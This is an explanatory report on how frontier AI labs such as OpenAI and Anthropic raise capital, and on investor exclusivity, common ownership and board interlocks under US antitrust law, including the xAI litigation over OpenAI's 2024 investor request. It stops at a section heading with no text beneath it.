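# Investor exclusivity, shared ownership and board ties among frontier AI companies

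## How frontier labs raise money and what their investors receive

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. One of them, Google DeepMind, belongs to a corporation that can pay for research out of its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and raise their money from outside. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230, according to figures from the data company PitchBook in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). By comparison, Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it listed its shares in 2012, and Uber raised about $20 billion before its listing in 2019.

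### Why the sums are so large

Most of the money goes on computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A lab needs compute to train and test new models, and needs more every time a customer uses one. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.28 billion of revenue. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

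Labs' heavier obligations are for future computing, because data centres take a long time to build and labs reserve capacity well before they know what customers will buy. Kahn found that Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that chip leases brought its commitments to as much as $750 billion. Many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion in hand after raising $141 billion, and that its cash flow for the half-year was positive. So investors' money seems to have served mainly to back promises to suppliers, with very little used to cover losses.

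When OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round in March, it described a loop in which more compute yields better models, better models win more customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. This is a company's pitch to its investors, but if it is even roughly right, a lab that fails to raise one round has less compute for its next model and a weaker case for the round after that.

### One funding round, step by step

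Private companies raise money in rounds, which they usually label by letter. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, meaning one that includes the new cash. The investors therefore valued the existing company at $900 billion and together received about 6.7% of the enlarged one (65 divided by 965).

A round begins with a lead investor, who negotiates the price and main terms with the company and usually commits one of the largest sums. Series H had four leads (the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital) and six co-leads. Other investors then ask to join, and the company decides how much each may buy, which is called the allocation. When investors offer more than the company wants to take, it can attach conditions to a place in the round, such as a promise not to invest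 in rival labs. Of the $65 billion, the largest cloud companies had promised $15 billion earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon.

Investors normally get preferred shares. If the company fails or is sold for a low price, they recover their money before founders and employees, who hold common shares, receive anything. If the company does well, they convert their preferred shares into common shares and take part in the gain. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, often at a price that depends on the next round. Amazon has used both. Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, says its stake in Anthropic consisted of preferred stock and notes with undisclosed conversion terms, and that some of the notes had become preferred stock by early 2026. Until such a note converts, the company may have to record it as a debt whose value rises with the share price. Mowshowitz attributes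 Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion to this effect.

Labs receive some of the money only if they meet performance targets. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026 but made $30 billion of it conditional on milestones, Nolan reported. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts Anthropic filed for its share offering that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, also agreed to lend to it by accepting up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions.

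Shares come with a contract called the investors' rights agreement. The law firm Nixon Peabody lists the rights US start-ups usually grant in it. Information rights entitle an investor to yearly and quarterly accounts, budgets and a table of who owns how much of the company. A pre-emptive right lets an investor buy enough shares in each later funding round to keep its percentage ownership. A board observer may attend board meetings and read the papers but cannot vote. According to Morrison Foerster, another law firm, companies typically reserve information rights for "major investors", whose shareholdings exceed an agreed size. A board seat gives an investor more power than an observer's role, since directors vote on strategy and choose the chief executive.

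The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture funds, publishes a model *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025). A company that uses it can withhold confidential information, such as its accounts, from an investor that counts as a "Competitor". A financial fund does not count as one if it owns less than 20% of any competitor and has no right to name a director there. A fund with only 1% of a rival lab therefore loses this automatic exemption if it also has a board seat. In a footnote, the drafters advise caution with strategic investors that may in fact compete with the company.

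These rights usually end when a company lists its shares, as Anthropic did on 19 November 2026, because a listed company must publish its accounts to everyone. Anthropic's voting structure also differs from that of most start-ups. According to its prospectus for that listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. A large holding in Anthropic can therefore give an investor much less say than the same percentage would elsewhere.

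### Who supplies the money

Venture capital funds pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, buy into young companies and hope to sell at many times the price within about ten years. Their size limits how much they can invest in a frontier lab. In 2025 the venture firm Notable Capital invested in Anthropic from a fund of a little over $1 billion, using roughly a tenth of the fund's US portion, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). That was at most a little over $100 million, in a round of $3.5 billion. Some firms raise more through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund that gathers many smaller investors for a single purchase. Menlo Ventures set up one of $750 million for Anthropic in 2024, and Thrive Capital set up a similar one for OpenAI.

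Asset managers and sovereign wealth funds can both invest much larger sums than venture funds can. Asset managers such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford invest other people's savings, mostly in listed shares. They want a stake in a fast-growing company before it lists, and they seldom ask for a board seat. Sovereign wealth funds, such as Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX, invest on behalf of a state. They can wait longer for a return than venture funds can, and some also hope to attract data centres or expertise to their own country.

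The largest sums come from strategic investors, usually cloud or chip companies that also do business with the lab or compete with it. These companies want their shares in the lab to gain value, and they want the lab to rent their servers or buy their chips. In OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The three companies committed nine-tenths of the total, although $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

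The stock market has recently become another source of money. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). A rival cannot realistically ask all public investors not to buy shares in a listed company. But a lab has to grow large on private money before it can go public, so the stock market does little for new entrants.

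### The old norm against backing rivals

Venture firms used to back one company in each new category and to regard investing in its direct competitor as a conflict of interest, because they worked closely with the companies they backed. Accel Partners owned 11.4% of Facebook when it listed and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and each firm had a partner on the company's board. A board member knows the company's plans and helps it hire and win customers, and can hardly do the same for its rival.

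Sequoia Capital gave up its investment in Finix to keep to the norm against backing competitors. In February 2020 Finix, a San Francisco start-up that builds payment systems, announced a $35 million round led by Sequoia, which already owned part of Stripe, a much larger payments company. According to Finix, Sequoia reported a conflict of interest soon after the announcement and offered to return its shares, board seat and information rights. Finix kept Sequoia's cash, $21 million according to Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020), and used some of the returned shares to raise another $10 million from other investors.

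Sequoia's exit from Finix was the first time in its 48 years that the firm had walked away from a deal over a conflict, according to Silicon Republic. Sequoia partner Pat Grady explained that the firm at first judged Finix not to be a direct competitor of any company it owned, but then came across "a variety of small data points" that changed its picture of the market. The case is relevant to AI because it shows that whether two companies compete can be a matter of judgement, even for an investor that knows both. Grady also described the exit as Sequoia's own decision, which suggests that the norm against backing competitors rested at least partly on a firm's reputation with founders and did not need a contract.

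In AI, the norm against backing rivals gave way within a few years, mostly because of the sums involved. At Anthropic's Series H price, a stake the size of Accel's 11.4% would have cost $110 billion. A firm that owns a fraction of one per cent and has no board seat knows fewer secrets and has less help to divide between rivals. The labs also needed more money than a separate set of backers for each could easily supply. By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied on an overlapping pool of investors, as Bloomberg reported in *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).

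Investors also feared picking the wrong lab, or none. More than 20 firms had turned Anthropic down in its early days, and Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the Inquirer that few large funds wanted to say they had missed both companies. After Sequoia, already a shareholder in OpenAI, joined a $6 billion round for Elon Musk's lab xAI, The Information likened backing several rival labs to buying an index fund. The older practice of asking permission before backing a rival continued for a while. Sound Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, got permission from the chief executives of both labs before it also invested in Anthropic.

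### Three ties between competing labs

An **exclusivity request** is a lab's request, binding or not, that its investors not fund competitors it names or describes. OpenAI made one in 2024. If the investors with the most money comply, those competitors have fewer sources of funding. Clark, in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, thought it reasonable, given the older norm, for a company to ask its venture backers not to fund its greatest competitors.

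**Common ownership** means that the same investor holds stakes in two or more competing companies. It can bring a lab money that investors would once have withheld under the norm of exclusivity. It can also make it harder for a newcomer to raise money, if an investor with a great deal at stake in one lab declines to finance a newcomer that threatens it.

A **board interlock** exists when one person, or one firm through its representatives, serves as a director or officer of two competing companies. To stay within the law, an investor with a board seat at one lab may have to skip a rival's funding round or buy shares in the rival without taking a seat.

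### The US antitrust statutes

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and added the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914. Six provisions of these laws are relevant to investor exclusivity, shared ownership and board ties.

| Provision | What it forbids, in plain words | Where it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements between separate parties that unreasonably restrain trade | An exclusivity request that investors accept |
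| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Monopolising a market, or attempting or conspiring to; a single company can break this rule alone | Exclusivity terms that a dominant lab imposes |
| Clayton Act, Section 3 | Selling or leasing goods on condition that the buyer avoid the seller's competitors, where this may substantially lessen competition | Exclusive dealing in goods such as chips |
| Clayton Act, Section 7 | Buying shares or assets where the effect may be substantially to lessen competition | Common ownership |
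| Clayton Act, Section 8 | Serving as director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size | Board interlocks |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Unfair methods of competition, including some conduct that the other statutes do not reach | Any of the three ties |

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both bring antitrust cases, though only the FTC can sue under Section 5. According to the FTC's guide to the statutes, the Clayton Act also lets private parties sue for three times their losses and for a court order against the conduct. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat*, listed in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs seeking those damages to show an injury that results from whatever makes the conduct unlawful. A lab that lost an investor to a rival's exclusivity request would therefore have to connect its loss to weaker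 competition.

Many ordinary contracts restrain trade in some sense. The FTC gives the example of two people who form a partnership and stop competing with each other. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court therefore read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, and courts now apply two main tests. The **per se rule** covers plain agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Courts hold these agreements illegal without proof of harm and without considering any justification.

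Under the **rule of reason**, the court weighs an agreement's actual effects and justifications. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The defendant can then show that the agreement has a legitimate benefit, such as protecting confidential plans. The plaintiff may still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

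Two labs that agreed on what to charge their customers would face the per se rule. Courts normally judge agreements between a lab and a purely financial investor under the rule of reason, because the two do not compete. That test requires economic evidence and often years of litigation. Group boycotts, in which competitors join an agreement to cut off a rival from something it needs, can fall under either test, depending on the facts.

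## What OpenAI asked of its investors in 2024, and how the court challenge fared

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, from investors that included Thrive Capital and Tiger Global. It also asked them not to invest in certain other companies. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, a Reuters report by Hu, Tong and Cai, lists five: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Perplexity and Glean.

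Anthropic, xAI and SSI were all building large language models and needed billions of dollars to do it. SSI was the new company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Perplexity runs an AI search engine and Glean sells a search tool to businesses, so OpenAI was more likely to compete with those two in selling finished products. Hu and colleagues took their inclusion as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more tools of its own. OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $11.6 billion in 2025.

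### What reporters learned

Reporters learned of the request from unnamed sources. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal were the first to name some of the companies, and Reuters then named all five. The Information named all but Glean, citing two people with direct knowledge of the request.

Hu and colleagues described the request as not legally binding. One of The Information's sources also said that investors had no contractual duty to comply and that OpenAI would not punish those that later backed a competitor. Another person, who had put a significant sum into the round, told The Information that an objection from OpenAI would not by itself prevent an investment in a rival. The request did not affect stakes in rivals that OpenAI's earlier backers already owned. Fidelity, for instance, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

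The request was in keeping with an older norm against backing rivals, but Hu and colleagues found it unusual that OpenAI had made a list. Even a request that no court would enforce can influence an investor, since a fund that hopes for an allocation in the next round has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Altman's sworn account

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later denied under oath that he had told any investor that joining the funding round depended on not investing in OpenAI's competitors. He said that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had done so either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted his declaration in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

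According to Altman, OpenAI told investors who were to receive its confidential information on an ongoing basis that they would lose this access if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. He said the restriction prevented misuse of sensitive information and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

Altman has some support from the National Venture Capital Association's model contract, which also lets a company withhold information from investors with close ties to a competitor. He did not say in the quoted passage where he would draw the line between passive and non-passive investments. Under the model contract, a fund with 5% of xAI and no board seat would keep its information rights because its stake is below the 20% limit. It might or might not have kept them at OpenAI.

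Musk and xAI told the court a third version, in which OpenAI had made exclusivity a condition of getting any shares at all.

| Account | Investors affected | What OpenAI discouraged | Cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and xAI | Everyone who wanted shares in the round | Funding any competitor | No place in the round |
| Reuters and The Information | Investors in the round | Funding the companies on the list | No contractual penalty |
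| Altman | Those with continuing access to confidential information | Non-passive investments in competitors | Loss of that access |

The three accounts differ greatly in what they would mean for a fund that wanted to buy a small stake in xAI, with no board seat and no access to xAI's secrets. If Musk and xAI were right, the fund had to choose between that stake and a place in OpenAI's round. If the reporters were right, it could own both but risked annoying OpenAI. If Altman was right, it would have lost nothing by buying the stake, as long as OpenAI regarded it as passive.

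If the fund wanted to lead xAI's next round and take a board seat, then on Altman's account it could do so and keep its OpenAI shares, but it would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential reports. This restriction mainly affects would-be lead investors, whom a young lab most needs. Losing information about OpenAI's finances could matter to a large fund with a great deal of money in the company, but it would deter few funds as much as losing their shares would.

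The press reports and Altman's sworn declaration may both be accurate. Altman denied that OpenAI had made exclusivity a condition of investing, and the reporters had not claimed that it did. In the passage the court quoted, he did not deny that OpenAI had asked investors to avoid particular companies without attaching a penalty. His declaration does contradict the account Musk and xAI gave the court.

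### From a charity dispute to an antitrust case

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In his first lawsuit, in March 2024, he said that OpenAI's leaders had promised him a nonprofit and then built a business. According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, he dropped that state-court suit and sued again in federal court in August.

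Musk's lawyers raised the issue of investors in the case on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the funding round. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2024), they added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI employee, as plaintiffs, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, as a defendant. They now accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to eliminate competitors by "extracting promises from investors not to fund them", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). The complaint contained 26 claims.

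Two weeks later the plaintiffs asked for four preliminary injunctions, court orders that restrain a defendant while a lawsuit is under way. One would have stopped OpenAI and Microsoft from making or enforcing any agreement not to invest in OpenAI's competitors. The others concerned board interlocks between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and its dealings with businesses in which the defendants had a financial interest.

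Judges seldom grant preliminary injunctions, because the defendant has not yet had a trial. A plaintiff normally must show that it will probably win, that it will meanwhile suffer irreparable harm (damage that money could not later put right), that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lets strength on one of these points make up for weakness on another, but the plaintiff must still raise at least serious questions about the merits.

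### The law of group boycotts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so xAI had to show who had agreed with whom. It argued mainly for the per se rule, under which it would not have had to prove any effect on the AI market. In a boycott case, that rule requires a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. An agreement between a lab and a purely financial investor is vertical, because the investor supplies capital that the lab uses.

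The Ninth Circuit described the classic group boycott in *PLS.com v. National Association of Realtors* (2022). A group's members deprive a would-be competitor of a trade relationship it needs to enter or survive in the market, often by persuading suppliers not to sell to it. For xAI's case to fit this description, OpenAI and Microsoft had to be competitors in AI that had agreed with each other to cut off xAI's supply of capital.

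In a hub-and-spoke boycott, a dominant company (the hub) presses companies at another level of the supply chain (the spokes) to shun its competitor. In *Honey Bum v. Fashion Nova* (2023), a dispute between two clothing retailers, the Ninth Circuit held that the per se rule applies only if the plaintiff proves an agreement among the spokes. Here OpenAI would be the hub and its investors the spokes. If each fund had separately promised OpenAI not to invest in xAI, those promises would have been vertical agreements with OpenAI, not a horizontal agreement among the funds. xAI needed evidence that the funds had some understanding with one another, for example that each gave its promise because the others were giving theirs.

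Without a horizontal agreement, xAI could still argue its case under the rule of reason. *Honey Bum* lists three features that can make a boycott unlawful under that test: it cuts a company off from something it needs to compete, the defendant has a dominant position, and there is no plausible argument that the restriction makes the market work better. A plaintiff must support these points with evidence about the market, such as a lab's other sources of funding.

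On 10 January 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC set out their view of the law in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on the facts or on how the judge should decide the motion. Much of the document was about board interlocks, but the agencies also made several points about boycotts that would help a plaintiff in xAI's position.

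They wrote that a boycott can fall under the per se rule even if it also has a vertical side and its organiser does not compete with the other participants. As an example they cited *United States v. Apple* (2015), in which Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers. The court condemned the conspiracy per se although Apple was a distributor of e-books, not a publisher.

The agencies also warned the judge against demanding proof of a formal agreement, because companies can agree tacitly. If one firm invites others to join a boycott and they act as though they had accepted, a court may infer an agreement from their conduct. An investor's non-binding promise or simple compliance with a request could therefore count, if the rest of the evidence pointed to a common plan.

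The agencies also said it is no defence that the victim found what it needed elsewhere. They relied on *PLS.com*, where the Ninth Circuit said that competitors can commit a group boycott without completely cutting off a rival's access. On this view, a lab that lost some investors to a boycott could still win its case even if it raised money from others.

The plaintiffs' complaint suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might amount to "an unregulated merger". But a single enterprise cannot make an agreement with itself, so the closer the two companies were, the harder it was for the plaintiffs to describe them as competitors who had conspired. The agencies said that whether the two were a single enterprise was a question of fact, and left it to the court.

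### The ruling of 4 March 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests. On the investor claim, she first considered Musk himself. In her view, he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, because xAI was the company seeking capital and he had given no evidence of an antitrust injury of his own.

At a hearing, the judge told Musk's lawyers that it was "quite dangerous" for him to present the case as if he and xAI were legally the same, or "alter egos", because doing so could expose him to liability in other litigation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. The lawyers confirmed that they did not intend to argue this, so she removed Musk from the claim and considered it as xAI's alone.

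xAI's main evidence that a boycott existed was three newspaper articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. These were hearsay, meaning statements from outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what they assert. A judge may consider hearsay at this early stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight. None of the investors involved had given evidence, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from even one. Investors had reasons to keep quiet whether or not the reports were true. Those in the round owned OpenAI shares, and some may have wanted to buy more.

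xAI did submit other declarations, but only with its final written reply, when OpenAI could no longer respond. Two contained the claim that investors commonly knew about OpenAI's condition. The third came from xAI's chief financial officer, who said that a large institutional investor had told him of the condition. He also said that a venture investor with a stake in OpenAI had declined to invest in xAI because of it. This was the only evidence before the court that the request had cost xAI any money, and it was second-hand. The judge disregarded the late declarations and added that they would not have changed the result.

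The judge also found no evidence that Microsoft had agreed to anything. The newspapers mentioned it only in passing, as an investor in OpenAI, and owning part of a company does not prove a conspiracy with it. Without an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI there was no classic boycott, and without evidence from investors there was no sign that they had agreed with one another. She did not discuss tacit agreements in her boycott analysis. To infer one, she would have needed evidence of how investors had responded to OpenAI, and xAI had very little. On the rule of reason, she wrote that the plaintiffs had "woefully failed to present an evidentiary record".

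OpenAI had offered a business reason for preferring investors who do not also back its competitors. Experienced venture firms can advise a young company on management and finance, and they do this better if they can see its confidential information. An investor closely involved with a competitor might misuse that information. The judge accepted this as a possible justification and noted that xAI had not rebutted it, but she did not decide whether it was OpenAI's actual reason. It applies more easily to a fund with a board seat than to one that owns a fraction of 1% and sees no confidential information, so it is a better defence of the terms Altman described than of a blanket request.

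To show irreparable harm, xAI could point only to the investor its finance chief had mentioned. It did not deny that it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from investors who also owned part of OpenAI. xAI replied that early leads are unusually valuable in generative AI, citing a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". Gonzalez Rogers thought the remark was far too little to prove so broad a claim.

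The judge could consider the $11 billion without contradicting the agencies' view that a victim's other sources of supply are no defence. The agencies were writing about whether a boycott is unlawful, while the judge was deciding whether xAI needed protection before a trial. A company could lose $500 million of investment to an illegal boycott, raise $11 billion elsewhere, and still be entitled to compensation later.

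### What the denial settled

A judge who refuses a preliminary injunction decides that the plaintiff has not justified an order before trial. The plaintiff can continue the lawsuit and return with better evidence. Gonzalez Rogers took no position on the disputed facts and called the eventual winner "debatable". OpenAI therefore cannot rely on her order as a finding that its request was lawful or that Altman's account was true. Altman had submitted his account in writing after the hearing, and xAI's lawyers had not cross-examined him on it.

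The judge ruled that Musk could no longer pursue the investor claim in his own name. She also dismissed the claim about board interlocks, because the two people concerned had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised it. xAI's Section 1 claim about investors survived, though it was weak.

The judge was more interested in whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. She called Musk's chances on that point a toss-up and offered an early trial on it if the other claims waited. She thought the entire case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028.

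### The case since 2025

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers set the charity and contract dispute for trial in March 2026 and stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. A stay suspends a claim without deciding it. Musk's lawyers kept open the possibility of a second trial, reserving the right in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) to update the facts at the start of what they called Phase Two.

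OpenAI had countersued Musk, whose company was a direct competitor, accusing him of a years-long campaign of harassment. Its complaints included a $97.4 billion offer for its assets that Musk and a group of buyers made in February 2025, which OpenAI called a sham bid. In August 2025 the judge allowed OpenAI's claims to proceed, as Arab News reported in *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*.

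Musk dropped his fraud claims in April 2026, shortly before the first trial began, which left two of the original 26 claims for the jury, according to Fortune (2026). Those two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the trial lasted about three weeks.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, SiliconANGLE reported in *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

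Neither the verdict nor an appeal against it would resolve the investor claim. The time limit that defeated Musk should not bar xAI's claim, since xAI went to court within weeks of the funding round. The trial may still have hurt xAI's prospects. Witness after witness described fierce competition in AI, and Gonzalez Rogers remarked afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought this testimony would make the antitrust claims no easier to prove. Under the rule of reason, it would count against any argument that OpenAI was dominant. A per se claim does not depend on dominance, but xAI would still have to identify a horizontal agreement.

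On 1 July 2026 the legal news service MLex reported in *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) that Gonzalez Rogers had sent the remaining claims to mediation. The mediator, R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, can help the two sides settle but cannot impose a settlement. Later that month Musk won an order that could lead the court to take up the antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism. At that point no court had ruled on whether OpenAI's 2024 request broke the law.

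If the claim goes forward, xAI's lawyers could obtain the evidence they lacked in 2025 by compelling investors to hand over their correspondence with OpenAI and testify under oath. A settlement would probably keep that correspondence private. Musk's company has already settled part of another antitrust suit, which it brought in Texas against Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. It settled with Apple, but the case against OpenAI continued and the court refused to let OpenAI see the settlement terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

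## How investor exclusivity can protect secrets or starve a rival of capital

OpenAI told the court that an investor who works closely with two competing labs might misuse one lab's secrets at the other. Musk and xAI said that OpenAI wanted to cut off its competitors' funding. Economists have theories for both explanations, though they developed them mostly for banks, suppliers and customers.

If a lab limits its investors to protect secrets, one would expect the limit to apply to those who see its confidential papers, regardless of how many other backers a rival could find. To starve a rival of capital, the lab has to restrict so many investors that those left cannot fund the rival together, whether or not the restricted investors know anything confidential. One limit can serve both purposes, since a lab may sincerely worry about leaks and still be glad that a competitor finds it harder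 to raise money.

### How secrets leak through a shared investor

A company raising money from outside investors has to tell them something about its plans, because otherwise they cannot distinguish it from worse companies. If it discloses its plans publicly, investors will accept a lower return, but competitors will learn the plans too. It can instead confide in a single financier, but this works only if the financier keeps the plans secret.

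Bhattacharya and Chiesa (1995), in *Proprietary Information, Financial Intermediation, and Research Incentives*, compared two ways of lending to competing companies that spend heavily on research. In the first, each company borrows from its own bank, and its technical knowledge stays with that bank. In the second, companies borrow from several lenders, and knowledge may spread among the competing borrowers. This can be useful, since a rival that learns of a discovery need not pay to repeat the research. But a company that expects its discoveries to reach rivals has less reason to pay for research. In an earlier discussion paper, Bhattacharya and Chiesa also raised the possibility that a bank could help its borrowers collude.

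An investor can pass on a secret without meaning to. Suppose an investor who sits on one lab's board knows from its budget that the lab will soon halve the price of its coding tools. If the investor also advises a rival on where to spend its money, that knowledge is very likely to affect the advice.

Yosha (1995), in *Information Disclosure Costs and the Choice of Financing Source*, found that better companies preferred one-to-one financing, even though secrecy can make financing more expensive. They had more to lose if a competitor learned what they knew. A leading lab might therefore ask for exclusivity only to protect its secrets. But a leading lab also has the most power to exclude rivals, so we can't tell from its strength which of the two it intends.

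### Companies that avoid sharing a bank

Underwriting, the business of selling a company's new shares or bonds to investors, provides good evidence that companies act on this fear. The investment bank that sells them learns a great deal about the company's plans. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2008) studied 12,016 share and bond sales by 3,353 large US companies between 1975 and 2003, and found that few banks had more than one client among the largest companies in an industry.

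That pattern could have been chance, so Asker and Ljungqvist looked at bank mergers, which can leave two companies in the same industry sharing a bank although neither chose to. They counted how often companies then hired a different bank for their next sale.

| What had happened to the company's bank | Switched bank for a share sale | Switched bank for a bond sale |
|---|---|---|
| It had merged with the bank of a top-three company in the industry | 94.4% (17 of 18) | 85.7% (12 of 14) |
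| It had merged with a bank that had no such client | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| It had not merged | 49.5% | 63.3% |

The middle row is important because the disruption of a merger could by itself drive clients away. For share sales, sharing a bank with a top-three company still raised the switching rate by about 31 percentage points after Asker and Ljungqvist controlled for factors such as company size and bank reputation. However, the groups of 18 and 14 are small, and the simple comparison for bonds was only marginally significant.

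Companies may avoid sharing a bank for reasons other than fear of leaks. A busy bank might neglect one client for the other, or help one take over the other. Asker and Ljungqvist separated these reasons by studying industries that the US government opened to competition, such as airlines, trucking and electricity. Before deregulation, two electricity companies in different regions belonged to the same industry but did not compete. They had as much reason as other companies to worry about neglect or a takeover, but little reason to hide their plans from each other.

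Before deregulation, companies seemed not to care whether a bank also served other large companies in their industry. Afterwards, a tie to one of a company's three largest rivals cut a bank's chance of leading the company's share sale by about a third. The change for bonds could have been due to chance. *Industry Expertise, Information Leakage, and the Choice of M&A Advisors* describes a similar reluctance among acquirers to share advisers with industry rivals, and attributes it to concern about leaks.

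Secrecy can make banking more expensive for companies even if nobody intends to exclude anyone. Asker and Ljungqvist found that banks raised their fees after deregulation, which makes sense if companies that refuse to share a bank with a rival have fewer to choose from. In the published version of the study (Asker and Ljungqvist 2010), they added that the wish to avoid sharing a bank had a substantial effect on how much companies invested.

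It is less clear how far this evidence supports an exclusivity request. Asker and Ljungqvist recount one close parallel, in which the bank Citicorp asked First Boston, which sold its securities, to withdraw from a group selling securities for Citicorp's competitor Manufacturers Hanover in 1987. But the companies that switched banks after a merger protected themselves by leaving, and their rivals could keep using the bank, whereas a lab that asks its investors not to fund a rival puts part of the burden on the rival.

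An underwriter sees much more than a passive investor does, so the study lends little support to limits on passive stakes. It also measured companies' fear of leaks rather than how often banks leaked.

### The objection that exclusion costs too much

In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the University of Chicago, argued that a monopolist could not profitably pay its customers not to buy from a competitor. Richard Posner and Robert Bork later developed the argument, and Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, modeled it formally and then countered it.

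A customer who promises not to buy from a newcomer wants compensation for losing the lower prices that competition would bring. In one of the model's examples, each customer loses 14 from monopoly pricing while the monopolist gains only 10. The other 4 is value lost because customers buy less at the higher price. The monopolist would have to pay each customer 14 to gain 10, so it does not offer the contract. On this view, an exclusive contract that companies sign probably has some useful purpose, such as protecting secrets.

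An investor who turns down a promising lab gives up a profit, and would want compensation too. But a lab has to compensate investors only for the profit they forgo, because the people who pay for AI models are not party to the contract. That could be much less than the lab would gain from having one fewer competitor, so the Chicago objection is weaker for exclusive deals with investors than for those with customers. The rival could offer investors a better deal, but it cannot sensibly offer more than it expects to earn, and two competing labs may well earn less together than one would alone.

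Rasmusen and colleagues answered the objection for customers by assuming that a newcomer needs a minimum number of them. Suppose there are 100 customers and the newcomer needs 15 to cover its costs. If a monopolist signs up 86, only 14 remain, which is too few. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the newcomer to stay out, and so loses nothing by signing. The monopolist can therefore get the signatures for almost nothing.

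### A $10 billion example

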